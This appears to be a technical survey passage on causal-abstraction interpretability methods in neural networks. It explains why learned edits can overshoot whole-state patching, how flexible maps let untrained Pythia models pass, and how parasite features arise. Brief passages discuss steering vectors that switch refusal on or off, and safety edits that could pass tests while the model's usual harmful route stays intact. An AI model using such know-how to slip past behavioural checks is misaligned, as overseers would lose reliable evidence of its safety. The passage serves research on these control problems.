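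Divergence can be harmful if it activates what Grant and colleagues call hidden pathways. They built a small network that sorts inputs into classes A and B, with a hidden unit that is active only when h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄ is positive, which never happens on natural inputs. To turn B into A, they added the difference between the average A state and the average B state, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), the same kind of edit that worked so well for context and memory. For the B state (0, 0, 1, 0), the edit raises the sum from −1 to 0.5, and the normally inactive unit alone changes the answer to A. For the other B state, (0, 0, 1, 1), the edit works through a unit that A inputs normally use. The edit succeeds 100% of the time, but the success rate can't be used to tell which of the two routes it took.

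The pathway an edit uses can affect how the network behaves in other contexts. In an extended version of the network, a number from the surrounding context can lead to a third answer, C. When this number is 0, the edit turns the first B state into A as intended. When it is 0.9, the edited network answers C, although 0.9 would never produce C without the edit. Grant and colleagues call this a dormant behavioural change. It is a problem for anyone who wants to use an edit to control the network, because tests in one context can't rule out a failure in another, and nobody can test every context. Grant and colleagues recommend testing edits in varied contexts and reporting any divergence outside the null space.

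They also propose a way to reduce it. One can collect natural states that already have the values the variables should take after a swap, and average them to get a target, h_CL. The counterfactual latent loss penalises an edited state for differing from this target:

L_CL = ½ ‖h_new − h_CL‖² − ½ cos(h_new, h_CL).

Adding a small multiple of this to the usual DAS loss favours subspaces whose swaps produce familiar states.

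In the three-neuron network, the target for a source of 5 is (5, 0, 5). The squared distance to it is 24 for the mixture and 16 for the third neuron. A swap along (1, 0, 1)/√2 reaches the target exactly and gives the right output. So the loss is lower for the third neuron than for the mixture, but it is lowest for a direction that includes the first neuron, which has no effect on the output. This supports Wu and colleagues' view that a good direction may extend well into the null space.

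On the price-check task, a small weight on the new loss reduced the divergence without lowering the IIA. Grant and colleagues then replaced the DAS loss with a version of the new loss that compares only the parts of the states that carry the variables. They tested it on artificial states with two meaningful features and 16 dimensions of noise. Along the two features, the distance between edited and natural states fell from 0.032 to 0.007, while the IIA stayed above 99%. The learned directions also transferred better to classes that weren't in the training data. Across 30 training runs, those with more divergence tended to be less accurate on the new classes, and divergence accounted for 73% of the variation in that accuracy.

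That is encouraging for control, but the transfer tests used only these artificial states and small classifiers. The loss reduces both harmful and harmless divergence, and an edited state can be close to natural states and still activate a hidden pathway. Grant and colleagues don't yet have a general method for telling which divergences are harmful.

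## Sentiment and grammar: when part of a state moves the output more than the whole

In GPT-2's residual stream, swapping even the direction that Makelov and colleagues accepted changed the output more than swapping the whole state. Results like this are common, which raises the question of whether the extra effect comes from the network or from how researchers train the swap.

Many of the examples come from grammar. *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) has 29 tasks built from pairs of sentences that differ in one feature and so need different next words. "The author near the senators" should continue with "is", and "The authors near the senators" with "are". "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed" can continue with "any", but if "The" replaces "No", the next word should be "some".

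They tried seven methods of finding a single direction for each feature, in Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The score for a swap is the change in log odds:

score = log[(odds of the source's word over the base's word after the swap) ÷ (the same odds before it)].

Suppose "is" is 20 times as likely as "are" before the swap, and "are" is 5 times as likely as "is" afterwards. The swap has raised the odds of "are" from 1/20 to 5, a factor of 100, so the score is log 100 ≈ 4.6. For each method, the researchers took the score for the best part of the sentence in each layer and averaged these scores over layers.

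Distributed alignment search (DAS) had the highest scores by a wide margin. On the one-billion-parameter model it averaged 10.74, while the next-best method, a linear probe, averaged 3.66. DAS also beat whole-state patching, scoring 3.94 to 1.40 on the smallest model. Tanyel and Ayvaz calculate that, across the nine model sizes, DAS typically scored two to three times as high as whole-state patching.

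*Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) reported a similar result for film reviews. The prompts had the form "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it. Conclusion: This movie is", with either two positive words or two negative ones. Each swap was scored by how far it moved the logit difference from its value on the base (0%) to its value on the source (100%). Swapping a direction learned by DAS scored 109.8%, although copying the whole state at the same place gives exactly 100%. Since the whole state includes that direction, the extra effect can't come from transferring more information.

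### What copying the whole state measures

Tanyel and Ayvaz use whole-state patching as the reference for every learned swap, because it involves no training and transfers only what the network itself computed. Let z be the logit of the source's word minus the logit of the base's word. The total effect is the change in z when the source input replaces the base input entirely:

T = z(source run) − z(base run).

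Whole-state patching reproduces T exactly when applied to the final token's state after the last layer. Only a normalisation step and the conversion to logits follow, and both depend only on this state, so the rest of the computation is the same as in the source run. Copying the states of every token in one layer also gives T if the two inputs have the same length, which explains the 100% on the film reviews.

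Patching the whole state at a single token in the middle of the network has an effect, G, that usually differs from T. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model from Alibaba, copying the state at either "sweet" or "cherished" in layer 2 moves the answer about half as far as copying the whole layer, because the output still depends on the other word. G can also exceed T, because a run that mixes states from two inputs may not behave like a run on either of them. A learned swap at a single mid-network token should therefore be compared with G.

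### Why a part can exceed the whole

Write Δ = h_s − h_b for the difference between the source and base states, and w for the gradient of z, which gives the rate at which z changes along each coordinate of the state. If an edit adds v to the base's state, then to first order, which means ignoring any curvature in how z responds,

change in z ≈ w · v.

Whole-state patching adds Δ, so its effect is w · Δ. A swap along a direction d of length 1 adds (d · Δ)d, so its effect is (w · d)(d · Δ). Now take a full set of perpendicular directions d₁, …, d_D, one for each dimension of the state. The pieces (dⱼ · Δ)dⱼ add up to Δ, and so

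(w · d₁)(d₁ · Δ) + … + (w · d_D)(d_D · Δ) = w · Δ.

The effects of the parts add up to the effect of the whole, so if one part has a larger effect than the whole, the other parts together must have a negative effect. The same holds for larger subspaces, as long as they are at right angles to each other, and for averages over many pairs of inputs.

Tanyel and Ayvaz give a two-dimensional example. The state changes by Δ = (1, 0), and the gradient of z is w = (1, 1), so z responds equally to both coordinates.

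| What the edit copies | Direction | Change to the state | Change in z |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole state | | (1, 0) | 1 |
| The direction in which the state changes | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| The direction of the gradient | (0.707, 0.707) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 |
| The direction halfway between them | (0.924, 0.383) | (0.854, 0.354) | 1.207 |
| The remainder, at right angles to the halfway direction | (−0.383, 0.924) | (0.146, −0.354) | −0.207 |

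The halfway direction has the largest effect any single direction can have. The variable lies entirely along the first coordinate, so this direction is not a purer version of it. Swapping along it has a larger effect because the swap also moves the second coordinate by 0.354, although the two inputs have the same value there. The remainder moves that coordinate back, so its effect is negative, and copying the whole state leaves the coordinate unchanged.

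(With a gradient of (0, 1), whole-state patching would have no effect, while the halfway direction would still give 0.5. This is the mixture of a disconnected and a dormant direction that Makelov and colleagues called an illusion.)

For a single pair of inputs, the largest effect of any one direction is

½(w · Δ + |w| |Δ|),

where the bars denote length. If w and Δ are at an angle θ of less than 90°, this is ½(1 + 1/cos θ) times the effect of the whole. At 45°, as in the example, the ratio is 1.207, and at 60° it is 1.5. When each pair in a task contrasts the same two answers, nearly the same gradient applies to all of them at the last state, so the formula also works for the average over pairs. Across such tasks in thirteen models, the median angle was 79.7°, which gives a ratio of about 3.3. By measuring this angle before training anything, Tanyel and Ayvaz predicted the largest possible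 effect to within 2.1% to 5.6% for the typical task in each model.

### Changing only the objective

The geometry shows how far a single direction could move the output, but the training objective determines which direction the search finds. Ordinary DAS minimises cross-entropy, −log p(y\*), which keeps falling as the source's word becomes more probable. It therefore favours a direction that moves the output further than the source input itself does.

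To test this, Tanyel and Ayvaz trained single directions at the last state with several objectives, from the same starting points. They used fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters, and 90 tasks, which included all the CausalGym tasks as well as tasks using film reviews, RAVEL's facts about cities and other entities, and the sentences with two names. In 1,124 of the 1,168 usable combinations of task and model, at least one single direction had an effect reliably larger than T.

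With cross-entropy, the effect of DAS exceeded T in 1,096 of those 1,124 cases. Its median effect was between 1.64 and 3.00 times T, depending on the model. Replacing the loss with a squared error, (effect of the swap − T)², which penalises overshooting as much as falling short, brought the effect to a median of 3.0% from T. The network, inputs and kind of edit were unchanged, so the excess came from the loss.

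Of the 28 exceptions, 27 are tasks in which the base's word is "ever" and the models already give it a probability below 1%. Lowering that probability further reduces the cross-entropy loss very little, so DAS left much of the possible effect unused. In one task with twenty names, no single direction could reach T in any model, because one direction had to work for many different answers. With 16 directions, DAS exceeded T there as well.

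The excess might also have arisen because the noun in CausalGym's agreement tasks often changes along with its number, for example from "senators" to "minister". Copying the whole state transfers both changes. If the change of noun pushed the answer the wrong way, a direction that carried only the number would legitimately do better. Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore built pairs in which only the number changed, and DAS still exceeded T in all 84 cases.

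### Inside the network

The comparison of DAS with whole-state patching covered each part of the sentence in every second layer of the six smallest models. With cross-entropy, DAS had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of 18,221 places, though the difference was often modest, with a median of 0.14 T at those places. The effect was significantly larger at 94% to 97% of places in the grammar tasks, but at only 53% to 81% in the other tasks.

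One objection is that a place may matter only in combination with another. If the network needs both "sweet" and "cherished" to produce its output, copying just one of them would understate its role. Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore also measured how much each place added when they copied it along with one other part of the same layer, and kept the larger figure, which they call G\*. The DAS effect still exceeded G\* at 15,998 places. At 4,300 places, DAS had an effect even though G\* was not significantly above zero. These effects were mostly small, with a median of 0.04 T.

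The loss had the same influence here as at the last state. A squared error with target T usually produced an effect larger than G, because most places carry only part of the total effect. With G as the target, the effect came close to G. The effect can also exceed G without training. In the tasks that allowed this comparison, the difference between two average states had 0.88 times the summed effect of whole-state patching, and the average gradient had 0.93 times that effect. The direction halfway between these two had 2.11 times that effect. An objective that rewards larger effects makes such a direction likely.

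### How a swap can redirect attention

Much of the excess inside the network comes from attention. An attention head at the last token gives each earlier token a score and converts the scores into weights, which determine how much it reads from each. A change to an earlier token's state can therefore affect the output through what the head reads from that token or how much weight the head gives it.

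Raising a token's attention score by 2.9, with the other scores fixed, would raise its weight from 5% to 50%. If the difference between the base and source states is at right angles to the direction the head responds to, whole-state patching doesn't change the score, to first order. Swapping only the component along a direction halfway between these two can still raise it, as in the two-dimensional example, because the halfway direction has a component along each. The last token then attends far more to that position than in the base run.

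Tanyel and Ayvaz measured this by holding all later attention weights at their values from the base run. Whole-state patching lost 10% of its total effect, while DAS lost 39% of its effect and 58% of the amount by which it had exceeded whole-state patching. At the 4,300 places where whole-state patching had no significant effect, DAS lost 75% of its effect. These cases resemble the hidden pathways that Grant and colleagues warned about. They don't require unusually large edits, because swapping part of a state never moves it further than copying the whole state would.

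The share of the excess that depended on attention was typically 57% to 72% when the model had to track a negation or a missing object, and 16% to 26% for agreement. No layers follow the last state, so attention plays no part there and the excess comes entirely from the geometry.

### The published scores again

Arora and colleagues suspected that part of DAS's lead came from its training. As a control, they replaced the right words with arbitrary ones, such as "dog" for "he" and "give" for "she", and trained the methods again. DAS could often make the model produce these words too. After they subtracted each method's control score, the probe led DAS by 4.24 to 3.34 on the billion-parameter model.

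Tanyel and Ayvaz also found that the benchmark's released code mixed up the token positions of the base and the source, which affected 19 of the 29 tasks. They corrected this and reran those tasks on the five smallest Pythia models. The difference of averages rose from 58–78% of the whole-state score to at least 96%, and probes did about as well. DAS still scored 1.9 to 3.7 times as much as whole-state patching. So the two simpler methods nearly match the effect of patching the whole state, and only DAS, which is trained to produce a large effect, goes well beyond it.

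This changes how to interpret the ranking more than it changes the findings about grammar. Arora and colleagues used DAS to trace how the billion-parameter model carries the negation in "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed". It moves from "No" to "that", then to "has", and finally to the main verb. Whole-state patching shows the same path. But in layers 6 to 8, DAS still gives effects of 1.1 to 1.4 T at "No", where whole-state patching gives at most 0.06 T. Holding the attention weights fixed removes at least 97% of these late effects. Someone who saw only the DAS results might conclude that the model still relies on the state at "No" in those layers.

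The sentiment score is a weaker example. Tanyel and Ayvaz reran the original code on the same model from three starting points and got an average of 114.7%, with an uncertainty range of 85.0% to 137.4%. The published 109.8% may therefore not really exceed 100%. Of seven models, only Pythia-410M looked clearly different from 100%, at 198.8%, and even its range included 100% once they corrected for the small number of prompts.

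Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is less sensitive to the problem because it counts only whether the answer changes. If whole-state patching already gives the right answer on every pair, a stronger swap can't score higher. When there is room for improvement, the excess effect often raises IIA too. DAS was significantly more accurate than whole-state patching at 8,800 of the 16,489 places where it had a larger effect. Two swaps can also have the same IIA even when only one of them gets most of its effect from its training objective.

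### Reporting both effects

Tanyel and Ayvaz propose that researchers report three things with any learned effect:

1. Measure whole-state patching at the same place, alone and together with one other part of the layer, and keep the larger figure, G\*.
2. Report the learned effect divided by G\*. If the ratio is reliably above one, attribute the excess to the direction that training chose, and don't count it as stronger evidence about the place.
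3. If G\* is not reliably above zero but the learned effect is, don't conclude that the network uses the place.

In each case they would also repeat the learned swap while holding attention fixed. The check takes at most five edited runs per test pair and no training. The table shows the results in Qwen2.5-0.5B, with all effects given as multiples of T. The first five rows are for the film review, and the last is for "I heard the doctor use the word vaccination and I felt very".

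| Place | Learned effect | Whole-state reference, G\* | Ratio | Learned effect with attention fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 0.44 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 8.5 | 0.09 |
| Last state before the output | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 | 2.98 |
| "I", layer 16 | 0.05 | about 0 | – | 0.01 |
| "very", layer 12 | 0.49 | about 0 | – | 0.43 |

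A researcher who had only the learned effect at "cherished" would think that most of the sentiment passed through this word in layer 10. By the whole-state figure, the word contributes about a tenth of the total, and the learned swap gives nearly the same figure once attention is fixed. Fixing attention makes little difference at "very" in the last row, so redirected attention can't explain every effect of this kind.

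The check doesn't establish that a direction is the right one. A ratio below one isn't evidence against a method, since a direction may carry its variable and still miss what the place contributes jointly with another place. A ratio of exactly one doesn't guarantee that the direction is right, because the mixed direction in the three-neuron network has the same effect as the whole state and would pass. GPT-2's name-position direction has a ratio above one, although other evidence supports it.

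G\* copies only the last token of each part of the sentence, and at most two parts at once, so it misses effects that depend on earlier tokens or on three or more parts together. The theory is also less accurate inside the network than at the last state. At 4,894 places, at least one trained direction had a larger effect than the theory's supposed maximum, mostly through attention. None of the models had been trained to follow instructions. The tests inside the network covered only single directions, and they included four larger models on just three tasks, where the results looked similar. The additivity result covers swaps of perpendicular parts and needn't hold for sparse autoencoders or non-linear maps, although whole-state patching can still serve as a reference for them.

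### Strength and steering

An effect larger than the network's own can be useful for steering a model. Tigges and colleagues tested directions learned from their short templates on real film reviews. The DAS direction reversed the model's preference between "Positive" and "Negative" in 53.5% of cases, compared with 16.8% for logistic regression and 17.4% for the difference of averages. The learned drug-name direction had a similar advantage. Neither result shows that the stronger direction better describes what the model does without the edit.

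When Tigges and colleagues removed a sentiment direction from the model's states, the model lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy at classifying real reviews. When they removed it only at commas, the model lost 36%, which suggests that it collects the sentiment of a clause at its punctuation. They also used a sentiment direction to steer GPT-2. Adding increasingly negative multiples of it made the continuations of an enthusiastic review more and more negative, and the text stayed fairly coherent.

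The extra strength of a learned swap doesn't always carry over to new inputs. Tanyel and Ayvaz trained sentiment directions on the film template and tested them on other templates, where the median effect was 0.83 T. On unfamiliar grammatical constructions, it was 0.45 T. In about half of these cases, no single direction reliably exceeded T any more. They didn't measure side effects, so it is unclear whether the stronger swaps disturb other behaviour more.

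They measured swaps, and steering by adding a fixed vector may work differently. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, studied vectors that make a model refuse requests or stop refusing them. Freezing all attention scores lowered steering performance by only 8.83% across three model families, so these vectors work mainly by changing what the attention heads pass on rather than which tokens the heads attend to.

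The distinction matters most for edits meant to make a model safer. An edit trained to remove a harmful behaviour might suppress it through a route the model doesn't normally use and leave the usual route intact. It would still pass any test that checks only whether the behaviour has stopped. Tanyel and Ayvaz raise this possibility but haven't tested it. Testing it would require a reference comparable to whole-state patching that works for edits with no source input.

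## Untrained language models that pass the test

Nearly every learned edit so far used a rotation to separate a variable from the rest of the state. The definition of causal abstraction requires only that an alignment map be invertible, so the map can also bend and stretch the space of states. This is useful if a network stores some variables in a way that no rotation can separate. But Denis Sutter and co-workers prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly mild conditions, if any invertible map is allowed, any network that solves a task passes the test for any algorithm that solves the same task. They also found maps under which language models with random weights pass.

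### The conditions

The theorem has five assumptions:

1. One can put all the possible inputs in a list, even if the list never ends. This holds for text and for digital images.
2. Different inputs give different states in every layer.
3. For every layer and every output, there is some state from which the later layers produce that output.
4. The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron left over in every layer.
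5. The network solves the task.

If these hold, some alignment map gives an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100% on every possible pair of inputs.

The result depends mostly on the second and third assumptions. Sutter and colleagues prove that the second holds with probability 1 for transformers, the type of network behind most language models, if their weights are random and they compute with unlimited precision. They also ran 1.28 million inputs through a trained equality network and found no two that produced the same state. The third can fail in a language model with a large vocabulary, because there may be words that the model can never rank first, but this seems to be rare.

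### A lookup table inside the map

The addition network illustrates the proof. Suppose it picks its answer from the 28 possible sums, and we want one coordinate of its state to hold S = x + y. The map assigns a unique number to each state that occurs on some input and writes that number into every coordinate. For example, the state for (1, 2, 3) might become (0.123, 0.123), and the state for (4, 5, 6) might become (0.456, 0.456). The first coordinate then determines the whole input, and therefore S, because 0.456 can only come from (4, 5, 6), for which S is 9.

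Swapping the first coordinate from the source (4, 5, 6) into the base (1, 2, 3) gives (0.456, 0.123). No input produces this combination, so we can choose which state it stands for. The combination identifies both inputs, so we can compute the algorithm's prediction, 9 + 3 = 12, and map the combination to a state from which the network outputs 12. The third assumption guarantees that such a state exists. There are infinitely many, because a small enough change to a state leaves the output the same, so every combination can have its own state and the map stays invertible. Doing this for all 999,000 ordered pairs of different inputs gives a perfect score.

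This does not depend on how the network adds. With (2, 4, 7) as the source, the right entry is 9 if the algorithm adds x and y first, and 12 if it adds y and z first. Switching to the second algorithm only requires changing the entries. A rotation cannot store such a table, because a rotation of two coordinates has only one adjustable angle.

The fifth assumption is needed because a swap changes nothing when the base and source are the same input. Inverting the map then gives back the original state, so no map can correct a wrong answer. The theorem therefore doesn't cover networks that can't do the task.

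### Learned maps on small networks

Gradient descent may fail to find a map that exists, so Sutter and colleagues compared three kinds of map in practice. The simplest leaves the neurons as they are, and the researchers search for the best set to swap. The next is a rotation, as in distributed alignment search (DAS). The most flexible is a reversible neural network, which repeatedly adds a function of one half of the state to the other half. Subtracting the same function undoes each step, and extra layers make the map more powerful.

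On the task of comparing two pairs of objects, rotations reproduced the pattern that Geiger and colleagues had found, in which the two equality variables were easy to swap in the first layer and much harder to swap in the third. With the reversible network, IIA was nearly perfect in all three layers. The decline in layer 3 therefore shows that a rotation can no longer separate the variables there, not that the information is gone.

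The algorithm that stores only the first object stayed at about 50% accuracy even with the flexible map, although the theorem suggests that a perfect map exists. The map got over 99% of its training swaps right when trained on 1,000 of them, but no more than 55% when trained on 1.28 million, so it could apparently memorise only a small set. The map is also hard to learn because the network places inputs with the same two equality values very close together. In layer 3, the smallest distance between the states of two such inputs was about 0.0003, compared with 0.015 for inputs whose values differed.

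With random weights, an equality network reached an IIA of over 80% under the most flexible map. During training, simpler maps gradually caught up.

### Two algorithms in one network

The theorem is an extreme case of a more general problem. Sutter and colleagues cite 2025 work by Maxime Méloux and co-workers showing that several algorithms can fit the same network, and that one algorithm can fit several different subspaces of it. It is sometimes harmless for several algorithms to fit. For example, an algorithm that stores only the left equality is a coarser version of one that stores both, and both descriptions can be correct.

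Other pairs of algorithms are competing explanations. "(A and B) or (B and C)" always has the same value as "B and (A or C)", but the two expressions suggest different intermediate steps. Sutter and colleagues trained networks to hold the intermediate variables of one version or the other in their second layer, so they knew which explanation was correct for each network. With rotations, the correct algorithm scored perfectly in that layer, while the wrong one scored about 0.75 in one network and 0.65 in the other. With the reversible map, both algorithms scored almost perfectly in both networks.

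The choice of algorithm matters for control because setting a variable has different effects in each. In the first, setting "A and B" to true makes the answer true whatever the other variable is, and no single variable can force it to be false. In the second, setting B to false makes the answer false, and no single variable can force it to be true. A flexible map seems to provide both kinds of control in the same network, but at least one of them must come largely from the map.

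(This was also a favourable test for rotations, since the researchers had trained the networks to keep the variables in separate neurons.)

### Pythia before and after training

The language-model experiments used the same kind of two-name sentences as the work on GPT-2. The high-level model's only variable is whether the giver is the first or second person mentioned. Sutter and colleagues trained maps on a million swaps in the middle layer of Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the two larger models learn the task during their own training.

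Models of all four sizes reached an IIA of 100% before any training. The two smaller ones did somewhat worse after training, perhaps because their states end up pointing in similar directions, which makes the information harder for a map to extract. The researchers found no good map in one of the five training runs of the largest model, though they suspect they hadn't tuned the search well enough.

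Across snapshots of the 410-million-parameter model, a reversible map with eight layers scored almost perfectly, even before training began. A four-layer map did nearly as well except for a dip at training step 1,000. The model started to manage the task at around step 3,000. Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect score only later in training, and a rotation came close only in the fully trained model. The rotation's score rose roughly in line with the model's performance on the task.

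In these experiments, the training and test sentences differed but could contain the same names. When the researchers tested with names absent from training, they could no longer find an alignment for the untrained model. The trained model still scored 100% with the flexible map and fairly high with a rotation.

### Whether this is control

An edit that makes an untrained model give the right name controls the model's output. A perfect score on all pairs also carries the guarantee from the definition, so the theorem implies that the model can be controlled through every variable of every algorithm that solves the task.

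This is less impressive than it sounds because, under the third assumption, some state already leads to each output. Getting a particular output only requires working out which state to write. In the proof, the map already contains the answer for every pair of inputs. In the experiments, a second neural network learned what to write from a million examples. The edit works because a trained network is attached to the untrained one, and the map has to run every time someone makes the edit.

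Which inputs the map works on depends on what it has learned. In the untrained Pythia model, it worked on new sentences that used names from its training data. A model with random weights has no mechanism for copying a name from the sentence to the answer, so the map had presumably learned, for each name, which states make the later layers favour that name. Such a map can't work for names that weren't in its training data.

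The proof requires only that the edited state produce the right answer, so the edit may erase other information the state held about the base input. IIA wouldn't detect this side effect, and Sutter and colleagues didn't measure it in their experiments.

### Ways to restrain the map

Reporting the network's own accuracy next to its IIA exposes the strangest cases, in which a model outputs the right person's name after every swap but not without a swap. Such a model can't be carrying out the algorithm. The comparison doesn't catch the more likely mistake in practice, which is attributing the algorithm to a network that solves the task by a different one.

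The most common restraint is to allow only linear maps. This worked well in the experiments above, where rotations distinguished the rival algorithms and tracked Pythia's progress in training. But even a linear map can build a variable that the network doesn't use, as happens with the carry in two-digit addition. Networks may also store variables non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some recurrent networks do, and that some language models place the days of the week on a circle and numbers on a helix, although a rotation can still isolate the plane that contains a circle. If a variable is stored non-linearly, a search limited to rotations will miss it, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that it isn't there.

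One could instead allow any map but penalise complexity. The drop in the number of layers Pythia needs suggests that complexity is informative, but nobody knows how much accuracy should justify an extra layer. The same question came up earlier with probes, because a powerful probe can learn a task by itself. Researchers suggested subtracting what a probe could memorise, or measuring the length of the description it needs, but never settled on one answer. Sutter and colleagues find the result with rotations intuitively persuasive but say they can't justify the intuition formally.

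Comparing the network with an untrained copy removes the need to set an exchange rate. The eight-layer map scores the same on Pythia before and after training, so its score is no evidence that training produced the variable. The rotation scores high only after training, which is evidence that training did produce it.

For control, the most useful requirement is success on new kinds of input, since anything used to control a network has to work on them anyway. The test with new names distinguished the trained model from the untrained one even with a flexible map. The researcher decides what counts as a new kind of input, though, and new examples of the same kind aren't enough. The maps for the rival logical formulas passed on swaps that weren't in their training data, but that didn't show which algorithm the network used. Nobody seems to have tried those maps on inputs of a different kind.

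### Testing the scores themselves

Nobody knows the right explanation of a real network, so it is hard to tell whether a wrong explanation has scored well. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) assembled ten systems whose correct explanations are undisputed. They include a gas of simulated particles that obeys the gas laws, a population of predators and prey, a network of genes, a simulation of the MOS 6502 processor, and a transformer whose weights were compiled from a known program for sorting numbers. For each system, they wrote the map by hand and prepared deliberately broken explanations. They used these systems to test more than thirty scores.

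Scores based on matching outputs, statistical similarity or how much information the states contain didn't reliably distinguish good explanations from bad ones. Scores based on interventions did best, but not all of them were good enough. In six further experiments, each with a subtle planted fault, IIA detected the fault in only two.

One reason is that IIA checks only the final output, so an explanation can be wrong about an intermediate step and still pass. Another is that it takes the researcher's word for which parts of the system are irrelevant. The score that Méloux and colleagues propose, the causal abstraction error, addresses both. It samples interventions on one or several variables, carries out matching interventions in the two models, and averages the difference between the results:

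error = average of D(high-level result, translated low-level result),

where D measures how far apart the two results are. Some of the interventions also put random values into the parts that the explanation leaves out. If those parts really don't matter, nothing should change. In the experiment with a hidden common cause, the error was near 0 without this step and near 1 with it. Two of the six faults went undetected unless the score included it, and the full version caught all six.

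For most systems, about 30 interventions were enough to detect a bad explanation, but rare mistakes take more interventions to find. For the sorting transformer, the wrong explanation differed from the right one only when the smallest number came first, which happens in one of every ℓ lists of length ℓ. The number of interventions needed grew in proportion to ℓ, and the size of the network made little difference.

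This is good evidence for testing the parts of a system that an explanation leaves out. Anyone who plans to edit the system has a practical reason to test them, because they can change the effect of an edit. But only two of the ten systems had any such parts, so most of the support for testing them comes from the six small experiments. The hand-written maps were also sensible. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their score doesn't by itself prevent someone from passing the test with a contrived map.

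### Changes of coordinates that do no harm

A non-linear map can be legitimate. In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) start from a correct alignment in which each concept has its own block of coordinates. They prove that any invertible change within a block, however non-linear, keeps the alignment correct. So does moving coordinates to new positions, if the record of which block they belong to moves with them. Any other change breaks at least one explanation built on those blocks, though it may leave others intact.

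They illustrate the danger with two bits, X₁ and X₂, each in its own block. Let the new coordinates be Y₁, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 otherwise, and Y₂ = X₂. Setting X₁ to 0 now means copying the current value of Y₂ into Y₁ rather than writing a fixed value, so the edit to one block depends on the contents of the other. The map in the triviality proof is the extreme case of this mixing, because it puts the whole input into every coordinate.

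Zaghw and colleagues also tried to control a concept this way. Their artificial data depended on four numbers, two of which they wanted to control. They trained autoencoders, networks that compress their input and then reconstruct it, with two blocks of two coordinates. Many settings of a block correspond to the same value of its concept, so the high-level model alone doesn't determine which setting to use. They chose the one closest to the current setting, to avoid changing the other number in that block.

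Because the researchers had generated the data, they could compute exactly what the output should be if only the chosen number changed. The edited output had a normalised squared error of about 0.007, the same as for an ordinary reconstruction. They then translated the edits into the coordinates of four other autoencoders, using a linear map fitted for each block, and the error was still at most 0.012. This method can set a new value without a source input, and the comparison also covers side effects. However, the researchers made the test easier by using labelled examples to match blocks to concepts and by discarding six of the ten other autoencoders for poor reconstructions. With a real language model, there is also no exact version of the edited output to compare against.

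## The carry in two-digit addition: control through a variable the model does not use

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses the carry in addition to show how even a linear alignment map can produce a variable that the network doesn't use. In 27 + 64 = 91, the ones digits add to 11, so a one carries into the tens column. In 18 + 11 = 29, nothing carries. If a language model has a variable for the carry, copying it from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81.

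Mueller and colleagues had already made the carry one of the targets in their MIB benchmark. Their high-level model is the school method, in which the ones digits determine the carry, which adds one to the tens. On Llama 3.1 8B, distributed alignment search (DAS) reached an average interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of only 54%, and 65% in the best layer. Mueller and colleagues suggest Llama may have no carry variable, or may store it non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues made the map slightly more flexible than a rotation, and the search succeeded. They then looked for signs that the success came from the map.

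### Reading along one direction and writing along another

In an ordinary swap along a direction r, which adds [r · (h_s − h_b)] r to the base's state, r determines both what the edit reads from the two inputs and where it moves the state. An invertible linear map that isn't a rotation can use a different direction for each:

h_new = h_b + [p · (h_s − h_b)] q.

Here p is the first row of the map's matrix and q is the first column of its inverse. The only restriction is that p · q = 1.

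Let a be a direction along which sums with a carry differ from sums without one, and let b be a direction that raises or lowers the answer by ten. Suppose both have length 1 and they are at right angles. We can then choose

p = a and q = a + λb,

with any value of λ, because p · q is still 1. The edit reads the carry along a and moves the state λ times as far along b. The network itself doesn't need any connection between a and b, because the map supplies one. Sutter and colleagues call the resulting variable a parasite feature.

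They prove that for a variable with two values, such a map gives a perfect score under three conditions:

1. Some direction separates the inputs into the two groups, with a gap between them.
2. Some direction steers the output. Far enough along it one way, the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts for one value of the variable, and far enough the other way, the answer for the other value.
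3. The gap between the groups is large compared with the spread within each group, so that a single λ can move the state far enough when the groups differ and not too far when they are the same.

An example shows how the proof works. Suppose sums with a carry have values between 1 and 1.2 along a, and sums without one have values between −1.2 and −1. Along b, every state lies between −1 and 1, and the answer changes beyond 4 or −4. A swap between the groups must then move the state by more than 5 along b to be sure of changing the answer, while a swap within a group must move it by less than 3. The two inputs differ along a by at least 2 in the first case and by at most 0.2 in the second. Any λ between 2.5 and 15 meets both requirements. The full proof also covers directions that aren't at right angles. (It relies on the network's unedited answers being right, too, because swaps within a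 group leave them unchanged.)

A rotation can't amplify the difference in this way. If two states differ only along a, swapping any subspace moves the base along b by at most half that difference. In the example, that is about 1, but 5 is needed. Sutter and colleagues prove a similar theorem for rotations, but it requires a much wider gap. In the example, each group would have to be more than 5 from the midpoint instead of 1.

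In the mixed direction from GPT-2's MLP, the part that affected the output was nearly dormant. Here both directions can be active in normal use, for unrelated purposes. The edited state may even be common on other inputs, so a check for unusual states could miss the problem.

### A grammatical rule that doesn't exist

In their experiments, Sutter and colleagues used a map that rotates the whole state and then applies a 2 × 2 matrix to two of the new coordinates. A swap copies the first of these. In their setup, the matrix adds only three adjustable numbers to an ordinary rotation.

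They first tried it on an invented rule, in which the gender of the subject determines whether the verb is singular or plural. "The man next to the counter" should continue with "is", and "The woman next to the counter" with "are". English has no such rule, so a model that has learned English should have no variable for it. But Pythia-1B distinguishes men from women and chooses between singular and plural verbs, so it may well have both directions the theorem needs.

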